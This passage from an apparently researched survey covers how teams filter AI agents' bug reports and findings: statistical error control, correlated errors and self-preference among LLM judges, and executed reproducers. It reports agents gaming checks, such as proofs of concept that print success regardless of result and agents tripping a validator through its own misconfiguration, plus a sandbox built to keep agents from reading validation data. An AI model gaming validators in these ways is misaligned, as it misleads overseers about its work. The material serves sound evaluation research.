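The published product implies that the failed third test halved the running product, as a p-value of 1 would have. The fourth test still raised it well above 10.

POPPER's guarantee requires that if the hypothesis is wrong, the null hypothesis of every test is true. The second test in the example may not meet this requirement. ZAP70 is active in T cells, which also produce interleukin-2, so the two could rise and fall together across tissues even if the gene regulated nothing. Without that test, the final product would have been about 5.8, and POPPER would not have accepted the hypothesis.

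POPPER uses a separate model call to check the relevance of each test. Huang and colleagues measured how often POPPER accepted hypotheses after they had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. At a nominal error rate of 10%, the measured rates on three sets of problems were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%. Without the relevance check, they rose to 13%, 34% and 30%. Combining p-values with Fisher's method, instead of using e-values, gave 31%, 26% and 17%. POPPER accepted about 60% of the true hypotheses, and on one set of problems it performed about as well as nine computational biologists while working almost ten times as fast.

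The error rate also depends on the underlying model. On the interleukin-2 problems, it rose from 8% to 78% when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are old, but a newer one can still invalidate the guarantee by designing or interpreting a test badly. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure in POPPER's runs, at 36%. Shuffled data are also an easy test, because shuffling destroys the misleading correlations that make a real hypothesis, such as the one about ZAP70, hard to judge.

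POPPER limits the error rate for each false hypothesis, but not the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. If a team used it on the 10,000 candidates in the running example, with an error rate of 10% and a hit rate of 60%, it would accept 300 real ones and 950 false ones. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work. A team could feed POPPER's final products into e-BH, but it would have to continue testing well past a product of 10, because releasing 300 of 10,000 candidates with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate requires e-values of at least 333.

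### Decisions in an endless stream

Some systems must accept or reject each finding as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow. *Online* false discovery rate methods handle this with a budget. Each test's p-value threshold uses up some of the budget, and each discovery adds some back.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a method called LORD. It starts with a budget W that is smaller than the overall limit α, and it spreads money over future tests in shrinking shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, which add up to 1. The p-value limit for test t is

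limit = γₜ × W + (α − W) × (sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier discoveries, where s is the test that made the discovery)

Sargsyan gives the example of an AI scientist that tries five ways to improve a program for classifying wines. The overall limit is 0.05 and W is 0.005.

| Test | p-value | Limit | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
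| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

The limit rises ninefold after the first discovery and falls again after the second test yields no discovery. A common improvement, LORD++, uses α instead of α − W for every discovery after the first, which would raise the limit for the fourth test from 0.0029 to about 0.0032.

Long runs without a discovery are a serious problem for triage. If the first 99 tests find nothing, the p-value limit for the hundredth is about 0.000002. A team that gets its p-values by ranking candidates against labelled false ones would need about 480,000 labelled false candidates to reach that limit. Using the same labelled set for every p-value would also violate the assumption behind LORD's guarantee that the p-values of false hypotheses are independent of all the others. The guarantee also applies only at times fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover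 an agent that stops right after a lucky discovery.

Sargsyan's main concern is that agents, or the people who program them, will not follow the rules, so the proposed system builds the rules into the software that runs the AI scientist. An agent can test a hypothesis only through this software, which updates the budget with each test, chooses the statistical test and calculates the p-value. The agent's code receives only exploration data, and each hypothesis gets its own separate validation data.

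An additional sandbox removes the validation files from the environment where the agent's code runs. In an adversarial test, the code couldn't read them even when it had the exact path. However, the main program does not yet start this sandbox, and the case studies ran without it. A sandbox also can't hide a public dataset that comes with a standard software library, such as the wine data.

In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, the system kept the false discovery rate near 1%, against a target of 5%, while testing every hypothesis at 0.05 gave a rate of 41%. Sargsyan also proved a version of LORD's guarantee in the proof language Lean. That version bounds the average number of false discoveries divided by the average number of all discoveries. It covers the usual false discovery rate only when the significance thresholds don't depend on earlier discoveries. Because LORD's thresholds do depend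 on them, the stronger guarantee still relies on LORD's original mathematical proof.

DISCO and POPPER share a weakness that enforcement in software addresses. Both need data that the agent hasn't already used and an accurate count of tests. But giving each hypothesis its own validation data uses up the supply quickly. Splitting 100,000 examples evenly among 2,000 hypotheses leaves only 50 for each.

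### Matching the method to the pipeline

*The Language of Betting* argues that betting scores should replace p-values in most statistical practice. Ramdas and Wang, in the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), see the two as complementary, and the running example supports their view. A team with 10,000 candidates, each scored once, could use each candidate's likelihood ratio as its e-value. At a 10% limit, e-BH would release fewer than five candidates from most batches, compared with about 212 for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. P-values are therefore the better choice for a fixed batch with one score per candidate, provided the dependence among them is not too troublesome.

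E-values are worth using when a team can keep collecting new evidence about the same candidate. DISCO suits audits of a fixed model, where another twenty queries are easy to run and the number of hypotheses is hard to predict. If the agent needs to study every output in order to search well, e-BH with a preset K is simpler and leaves the selector unrestricted. POPPER suits a single important claim that has several testable consequences, such as a gene's role in a disease. LORD suits a service that must act on each result immediately and makes discoveries often enough to replenish its error budget.

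None of the sequential methods works well for suspected software flaws. Whether a flaw exists is usually a single fact about one piece of code, and a second opinion on the same report adds little independent evidence. A team can still use e-BH if it has a separate, valid test for each flaw, but if one test can show whether a flaw is real, running it is better than accumulating bets.

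## What happens when the filter makes the same mistakes as the agents?

If the filter accepts the same false claims as the agents, it will pass far more false candidates than expected from its test results. At least one agent has judged each false candidate in the queue to be true, while most claims that any good model would reject never became candidates. The relevant false-alarm rate is therefore the filter's rate on false claims that an agent has already accepted.

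Suppose the filter in the running example passes 10% of false claims in a general test but 40% of the agents' own false candidates. It still passes 450 of the 500 real findings, but it passes 3,800 of the 9,500 false candidates instead of 950. Precision falls from 32% to about 11%, and reviewers check more than nine candidates for each real finding instead of three. A 40% rate is realistic, since the three judges in Li's study of coding agents had median false-alarm rates of 40% to 66% on the agents' failed patches.

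### How a modest correlation raises the rate

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Let a be the share of false claims that the agent believes, f the share that the filter believes, and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Then

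share that both believe = a × f + r × √(a(1 − a) × f(1 − f))

Dividing by a gives the filter's false-alarm rate on the claims that convinced the agent:

f + r × √(f(1 − f) × (1 − a) / a)

If the agent and the filter each accept 10% of false claims, the filter accepts a share 0.1 + 0.9 × r of the false claims the agent accepted, where r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of one third therefore gives the 40% above. If the agent accepts only 1% of false claims and the filter still accepts 10%, a correlation of 0.1 gives about the same share. The filter may therefore still accept a large share of the few mistakes a careful agent makes.

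Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly downloadable models judge the same statements from five datasets. When they read the models' judgments from internal activations, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family (a developer's series of related models) and 0.26 for models of different families. With a and f at 10%, switching from a filter of the same family to one of a different family lowers the false-alarm rate from 42% to 33%, but raises precision in the running example only from 10% to 12%.

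The measured benefit was small too. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the activations, the share was slightly higher for models from different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team gains more by testing particular pairs than by choosing a different developer. These models judged ready-made statements, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

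### Measuring it on the agents' own candidates

To measure how often the filter accepts false candidates, a team can run it on the false ones in the random sample of unfiltered candidates labeled for calibration. The result includes the effect of shared mistakes, whatever causes them. With 300 false candidates, a measured rate of 40% is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way. The labels have to come from the ground-truth check, because another model with the same blind spot would label some false candidates as real and make the filter look better than it is.

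To learn whether a different filter would do better, the team can group the filter's errors by the model that proposed each candidate. The invented example below uses two models, each as both an agent and a filter.

| Filter | False candidates from agent A that pass | False candidates from agent B that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% |
| Model B | 25% | 15% |

As a filter, model A passes 40% of its own false candidates and 20% of model B's. Model B passes 25% of A's and 15% of its own, so A's mistakes seem to be more convincing in general. Only the remaining 10 points of model A's 20-point gap suggest that models are more likely to pass a mistake because it is their own. With 400 labelled false candidates from each agent, that 10-point estimate is still uncertain by up to about 8 points. If the team uses agent A, it can compare the two filters' pass rates on A's false candidates,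 40% and 25%, as long as it also compares their hit rates, because model B may just pass fewer candidates of every kind.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the uncorrected comparison can misstate a judge's bias towards its own model family. Judges from four families compared pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen answers 62% of the time, compared with 54% for the other families' judges, and the Yi judge favoured Yi answers 50% of the time, compared with 42%. Both families got about 7.6 points of extra support from their own judge, although the 62% and 50% rates alone would make Qwen look biased and Yi impartial. Across all four families, the extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

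With more models, a regression can make the same correction. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses one with separate terms for each judge's strictness, each answering model's quality and whether the two models share a family. Among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, it found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

A team can also look for shared mistakes without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. For a bug report, the pair could be "this function checks the length of its input" and "this function doesn't check the length of its input". Counting these contradictions gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept only the false statement.

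### How often models are wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

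Models may agree on wrong answers more often than chance because some wrong answers seem right to people too, so the agreement doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. This hardly matters for triage, because a false bug report that would seem right to any reader gets past the filter whether or not the models share a flaw.

Kim and colleagues also had the best model from each company grade the other models by comparing their answers with its own. These graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had given the same answers themselves.

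Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at whether judges are more generous to models that resemble them. Their similarity measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Similarity here means agreement beyond what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to accept more answers from models similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this arises because accurate models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after removing the effect of accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama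 model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

### Does a model go easier on its own mistakes?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. The models checked their own solutions, those from their own family and those from other families. The researchers measured the gain from checking as the checker's precision minus the share of all solutions that were correct. In the running example, that gain is 27 percentage points with a 10% false-alarm rate and about 6 points with a 40% rate.

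Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems also accepted more of their own and their family's wrong solutions, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles, where a solution is often easier to check than to find, than with factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver.

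*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after correcting for some models being more lenient and some mistakes being harder for any model to spot. At those ratios, a filter that passes 10% of other models' false candidates would pass between 20% and 49% of its own.

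These models were poor checkers in general, accepting 71% of their own wrong answers, so the ratios may not hold for a strong filter. A common remedy, having the same model solve the problem afresh, provides only weak confirmation. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is favouritism. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models choose between their own answer and another model's on problems with known solutions. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those were better. But when Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% on general knowledge. Judges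 made this mistake less often when they reasoned at length before deciding.

A judge that got a question wrong may also have difficulty judging other answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this difficulty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

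The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A team can avoid favouritism by using a different model as the filter. But if the candidates are hard to judge, another model of similar ability will probably pass them too, so the team needs a stronger model or better evidence.

Other results are also mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking eight answers to medical questions placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for a judge's own family after controlling for quality and difficulty. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' solutions, so a filter from another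 family is little use if it isn't good enough at the task.

A filter should judge each candidate in a new conversation, which easily removes one cause of leniency. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of the same action in a new conversation and in the conversation where it had seemingly just taken place. Models rated their own code patches more favourably in the same conversation, especially the incorrect ones, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.89. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. Tests on stored examples by other models or people can miss this bias, because it was much weaker or absent for such work.

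### What a second model adds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests a task closer to bug finding. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by one model. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. When a model from another developer did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%.

That pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from using a better model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one. Song also measured which errors reviewers found, which is more useful for choosing agents than for predicting whether a filter would accept a false report.

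Teams should be careful about treating agreement between agents as confirmation. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of models and software on a production codebase and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. About 38 of these (14.3%) were each found by only one model, so a rule requiring two models to report a flaw would have discarded them. Each model also rechecked its own reports in a separate session, but the researchers didn't count this as independent proof and added a separate review of the source code and working demonstrations.

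### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A team may hope that a panel of filters will average out individual mistakes. Suppose k judges have equal error rates, and r is now the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If the errors were independent, the variance of the panel's average error would be 1/k of a single judge's. With correlated errors it is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

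because each judge's errors also vary with those of the other k − 1. A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The effective number of independent judges is k when the k judges' errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. If the average correlation r stays the same, adding judges can't raise this number above 1/r.

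In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

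The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But Kohli found that differences in how hard the sentences were, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

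A second filter can still be useful when its errors are correlated with the first's. Suppose the team in the running example adds another filter with the same error rates and passes only candidates that both accept. If their errors were independent, about 405 real and 95 false candidates would pass, a precision of 81%. With a correlation of 0.391, about 423 real and 429 false candidates pass, which still raises precision from 32% with one filter to 50%. However, the second filter then removes only about half of the false candidates that the first lets through, instead of nine tenths.

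In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges that pick the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small models two prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Sharing a prompt style did not increase the correlation. Sharing a model family increased it on one dataset but not on another, so neither fully explains the shared mistakes.

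The stronger judges shared more of their errors, as this comparison on the same 400 pairs of answers shows.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, one prompt each | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
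| All six strong models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six strong and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number and raised the majority's accuracy a little. But the most accurate panel was three strong models from different companies, which had the lowest effective number. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, so a team that chose judges by this number alone could pick a diverse panel of inaccurate judges.

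The average correlation can also hide a problem in part of a panel. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority's decisions became less reliable.

Most of these experiments involve exam questions, sentences or preferences between answers. Judges of bug reports and audit findings can inspect code or transcripts. This might make their errors less alike, or they might all miss the same subtle fact. A team can calculate the correlation between errors on its own labelled candidates. It should calculate this separately for real and false candidates, because shared misses may be more or less common than shared false alarms.

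### When one extra signal decides

Shu (2026) argues in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* that a panel's average correlation can hide the cases where extra evidence helps. Seven models judged 3,241 programs without running them, and their majority vote was right 82.4% of the time. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The effective number of judges hardly changed, which suggests that the tests added nothing.

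But replacing one of seven votes can change the outcome only when the vote is 4 to 3. That happened for 16.2% of the programs, and replacing a randomly picked judge's vote with the test result raised accuracy on those by an average of 11.2 percentage points. Always replacing a vote from the majority side raised overall accuracy to 85.6%. A team could therefore run the tests only after a 4-to-3 vote and get the same decisions as if it had run them every time.

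The experiment favours the tests because the full set, including the fifth that Shu ran, also defined which programs were correct. A correct program could therefore never fail them. The test result alone was right 87.6% of the time, which was better than giving it one vote among seven. A team with such a good signal should probably let it overrule the panel.

Checking only close votes also misses most of the panel's mistakes. The judges were wrong more often when the vote was close, but 370 of their 569 errors came with a larger majority. To find those errors, a team also has to check some of the candidates on which its judges agree.

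## Which checks do not depend on the agents' own reasoning?

Models on a panel can agree on a false finding because they share an assumption, and another model may well share it too. A team can get more independent evidence by hiding the agent's argument from the reviewer, using a reviewer from another model family, or running a test on the real system. The first two methods still rely on a model's reasoning. A test can produce a result without relying on that reasoning, but the result resolves a narrower question than whether the finding is real.

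### Hiding the argument

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten models as judges of answers to factual questions, with or without the reasoning that led to each answer. A small model had written the answers, and about 23% were right. The table shows three of the judges, with rates and d' calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Shown | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
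|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | answer only | 94% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | answer and reasoning | 94% | 74% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | answer only | 91% | 45% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | answer and reasoning | 75% | 23% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | answer only | 91% | 29% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | answer and reasoning | 56% | 8% | 1.6 |

The reasoning misled Llama, the weakest of the three judges. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence, and the other two did accept far fewer wrong answers. But they also rejected more right answers, and d', which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, did not rise, so the reasoning may mainly have made them stricter. All the judges accepted more wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning instead of the small model. Bug-hunting agents are usually strong models too, so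 their arguments could mislead even a good filter.

The reviewer should also choose its own tests. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges read a proposer's answer and a critic's response. On puzzles that require finding a rule for transforming grids, at least 89% of wrong acceptances occurred because the judge adopted the proposer's rule and reran the proposer's examples without trying the rule on the grid held back for testing.

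Starting a new session is an easy way to hide the argument, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of work with planted errors, using a score that combines precision and hit rate. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, clearly better than a second review in the original session (21.7%). But its lead over a single review in the original session (27.1%) could be chance. An earlier version of the paper, based on the first of three runs, had reported a clear advantage over the single review too.

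Assessing each candidate in a separate session also keeps one verdict from influencing the next. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that assessed several criticisms of a scientific paper in one conversation. After concluding that one reviewer had read the wrong paper, it applied nearly identical reasoning to every later criticism from that reviewer. A filter that assesses similar bug reports in one session could likewise repeat a mistaken verdict across the batch.

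### Refute-or-Promote

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a pipeline that combines all three methods. Over 31 days, Agarwal used it on seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Agents searched separate parts of each target and had to explain why each candidate they found might be wrong. The candidates then went through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the reviewers see |
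|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the flaw is real and two try to refute it | The two opponents see only the claim |
| B | Two agents argue for the flaw and three against, one of them a more capable model | Some see the full discussion, some only the claim |
| C | Agents test the flaw on real software and challenge its severity rating | The results of the test |
| D | A critic from another model family reviews the finding | A short summary and where to start in the code |

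A candidate passes Stage A only if neither opponent refutes it from the code and the agent in favour plausibly explains how someone could exploit it. A candidate with strong arguments but no successful test can continue to Stage D with a warning.

The pipeline rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal used the consolidated protocol in the two later campaigns, on the colour-management library lcms2 and the cryptography library wolfSSL, where it rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%). The critic from another model family rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages. In one campaign, it also found mistakes in three of 19 proposed repairs that the original model family had approved.

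The pipeline's rejection rate doesn't show whether its rejections were right. Discarding four candidates in five at random would give nearly the same rate, and the pipeline rejected at least one real vulnerability. Outsiders' decisions about the surviving candidates are better evidence. About 36 candidates survived, and outsiders had accepted 12 security findings, four with official vulnerability numbers and eight as merged fixes. Others were still under review, so the pipeline's final precision is unknown.

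It is also unclear how much each stage contributed. Agarwal was the only operator, assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, and never removed a stage to measure its effect. The stage figures are also inconsistent. Agarwal reports that Stage A rejected 63% of the starting pool and Stage B rejected 42% of the remainder, which would leave about 37 candidates. About 36 survived, so later stages could have rejected only one or two, but Agarwal attributes five rejections to the critic. Some campaigns ran several waves of candidates, which may explain the mismatch.

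Even if the five are right, another reviewer from the original model family might have caught some of them. Switching families did help in experiments by Lu and colleagues. They suggest that some models gain little from rechecking their own work because they already check it while solving the problem. Qwen3 models showed signs of such checking in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

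### Ten reviewers and one test

The strongest evidence for Stage C is a failure that occurred before Agarwal made testing mandatory. More than 80 agents examined OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. They reported that its code for encrypted messages reacted differently depending on how a message had been altered, which could help an attacker recover secret data. All ten agents assigned to review the finding endorsed it, including a more capable model acting as arbiter.

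Another agent, with no access to the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. If the flaw existed, two of the cases should have given different results, but their results were identical, so an attacker would have had nothing to observe. The reviewers had all relied on an assumption that is true for the original message but false for the altered ones.

If the ten reviewers had been independent, each with a 40% chance of accepting a false finding, all ten would have accepted it about once in 10,000 times. Their unanimous agreement was therefore as much a sign of a shared assumption as of a real flaw. The agent that ran the test didn't have to notice this assumption, because the program's output contradicted the conclusion.

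Agarwal partly blames a habit carried over from reviewing the C++ standard, where agents can only reason about the text. They kept working that way on OpenSSL, even though they could have run the code.

### Evidence that ordinary code can measure

XBOW, a company whose agents look for security flaws, builds its pipeline around tests that don't depend on the agents' own reasoning. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt explained that asking a model whether a flaw was real gave too many false positives. Letting agents run commands didn't solve the problem. One agent wrongly confirmed that it could read a protected file on the target, when it had read the file on its own machine.

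XBOW asks the agent for evidence that ordinary code can check. For example, the team places a long random string where an outsider shouldn't be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, it has almost certainly gained access it shouldn't have, because nobody could guess it. For other kinds of flaw, the code repeats the agent's action and measures the effect itself.

These validators can still be wrong. Agents found ways to produce the expected signal without exploiting the target, for instance through a mistake in the validator's settings. Random strings are harder to fake, but placing them requires control over the target, which XBOW doesn't have in most bug-bounty work.

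The choice of evidence also determines how strict the check is. To confirm that an agent can read private files, a validator might accept a copy of one standard file or require a program that retrieves any file on request. Dolan-Gavitt expects the easier requirement to produce more false positives and the harder one to miss more flaws.

The running example shows how large that tradeoff can be. Suppose agents can produce valid evidence for 40% of the real candidates, and 0.1% of the false ones pass by mistake. The check then passes 200 real findings and about ten false ones. Its precision is 95%, compared with 32% for the original filter, but it misses 300 real findings instead of 50.

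### Passing for the wrong reason

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, applies a similar rule to its own agents. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) reports that a candidate becomes a finding only when it comes with a self-contained program that reproduces the failure on the real code and that someone other than its author can run.

The foundation's pipeline has much the same stages as Cloudflare's, but its agents coordinate through a shared code repository rather than through a central program that assigns work. For each candidate, an agent must name an entry point an attacker can reach, a property that should always hold, a way that property might fail, and an observable sign of failure, so reporting that some code "looks risky" is not enough.

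Reproducers expose many false candidates, but Baxevanis describes three ways in which one can pass for the wrong reason:

- The program crashes only in a debug build, a version for developers with extra checks. The version that users run carries on.
- The reproducer feeds an internal function a value that no attacker could supply, because the program rejects such values earlier.
- A formal proof is valid but proves the wrong statement, such as one that would be true whatever the code did.

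Agarwal also describes a wolfSSL test that seemed to confirm a leak but had measured its own calculation instead of the library's behaviour.

In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had agents write proofs of concept for 20 known flaws in Java programs. In 338 runs, 116 proofs passed the pipeline's own checks, but only 65 of them reached the code containing the flaw. Some of the others printed a success message regardless of the result. Others imitated the flaw in their own code or presented ordinary use of a function as an attack.

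When a proof only had to finish and print a success message, 30 of the 52 that passed (58%) never reached the flaw. The share fell to 21 of 64 (33%) when a proof also had to run through a location that the pipeline had chosen in advance. The agents also received more guidance in that version, so the stricter check may not account for the whole drop. The models are now old, but the problem remains whenever the agent controls the signal that counts as success.

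A team can have separate code run each reproducer on the version that users receive, through an entry point open to attackers. The team can also run the same reproducer on a version without the suspected flaw, where it should fail. For each surviving candidate, the Ethereum Foundation also checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a normal configuration and how the cost of an attack compares with the damage. A person makes the final decision.

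### Real findings that a demand for proof discards

Proving a flaw is harder than spotting it, so a team that discards every finding without a proof will lose real ones. *Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates the agent from the program checking its evidence. Even with basic facts from the public advisories, the system produced verified proofs for only ten of 25 known flaws in web applications, so such a team would have lost the other 15. With so few cases, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, and it should rise as agents improve.

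Some flaws are especially likely to fail such a demand. Baxevanis warns that single agent sessions miss bugs that arise only from a particular sequence of valid steps, and recommends having agents suggest sequences for a conventional testing tool to run. *Antiproof* (2026), which describes another system for finding and proving flaws, notes that special hardware and outside login services can be hard to simulate. A poor simulation can hide a real flaw or produce a false one.

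A test can also exclude the input that triggers the bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a test for a hardware driver and assumes a value lies between 0 and 16, as it does in normal use. The real driver also accepts negative values, which cause the error. An analysis tool correctly finds no error in the test, but the bug is still in the driver.

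A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is therefore much weaker evidence than the OpenSSL test, which directly measured whether the claimed effect existed. The pipeline should record unproved candidates as unresolved, not false. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) takes this approach with a verifier that runs a proof in an isolated environment when it can and otherwise lists the conditions it couldn't confirm.

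Unresolved candidates can still be worth reviewing. In the running example, suppose the team accepts the 200 real and ten false candidates that pass the executed check, then reviews the rest of what the original filter passes. If the filter passes everything the executed check does, this extra review finds 250 more real flaws and adds 940 false alarms, fewer than four per flaw. That is worthwhile if missing a flaw is as bad as ten false alarms. The team then gives candidates with a proof priority in the queue but doesn't remove others for lacking one.

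### What a test cannot settle

Even a perfect reproducer shows only that something happens under certain conditions. Whether that behavior is a vulnerability, and how serious it is, depends on what the software should protect and how people use it. Anthropic similarly notes that a proof of concept shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable, but not that an attacker could use it to cause harm.

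Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team judged five of a batch of 45 reports to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. About 91% of the reports therefore described real defects, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. Reproducing all 41 defects would not have shown which five were vulnerabilities.

Some projects publish rules for which bugs count as security issues. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, excludes bugs that appear only with debugging features or require fake hardware, and actions by users who already have the necessary privileges. The kernel's developers will treat these problems as ordinary bugs even if someone can reproduce them. A team can give its filter these rules, although applying them still takes judgment.

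Severity ratings show a similar gap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. As Help Net Security notes, severity depends on how people deploy the software and what access an attacker must already have, which is hard to tell from source code.

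Tests can't establish what a program's designers intended. Dolan-Gavitt notes that some home storage applications are designed to let users read every file on the server, so an agent can retrieve a planted string without finding a flaw. XBOW (2026) describes an interface that returned more data than expected. No specification defined the correct behavior, and someone spent about an hour searching public documents and asking around to become reasonably confident about the finding.

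A single transcript can prove that an AI model did something once, but not that it tends to do so. Repeating the test on new prompts, as DISCO does, gives an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs on similar prompts. The estimate doesn't explain the behaviour, and someone usually still has to interpret the outputs.

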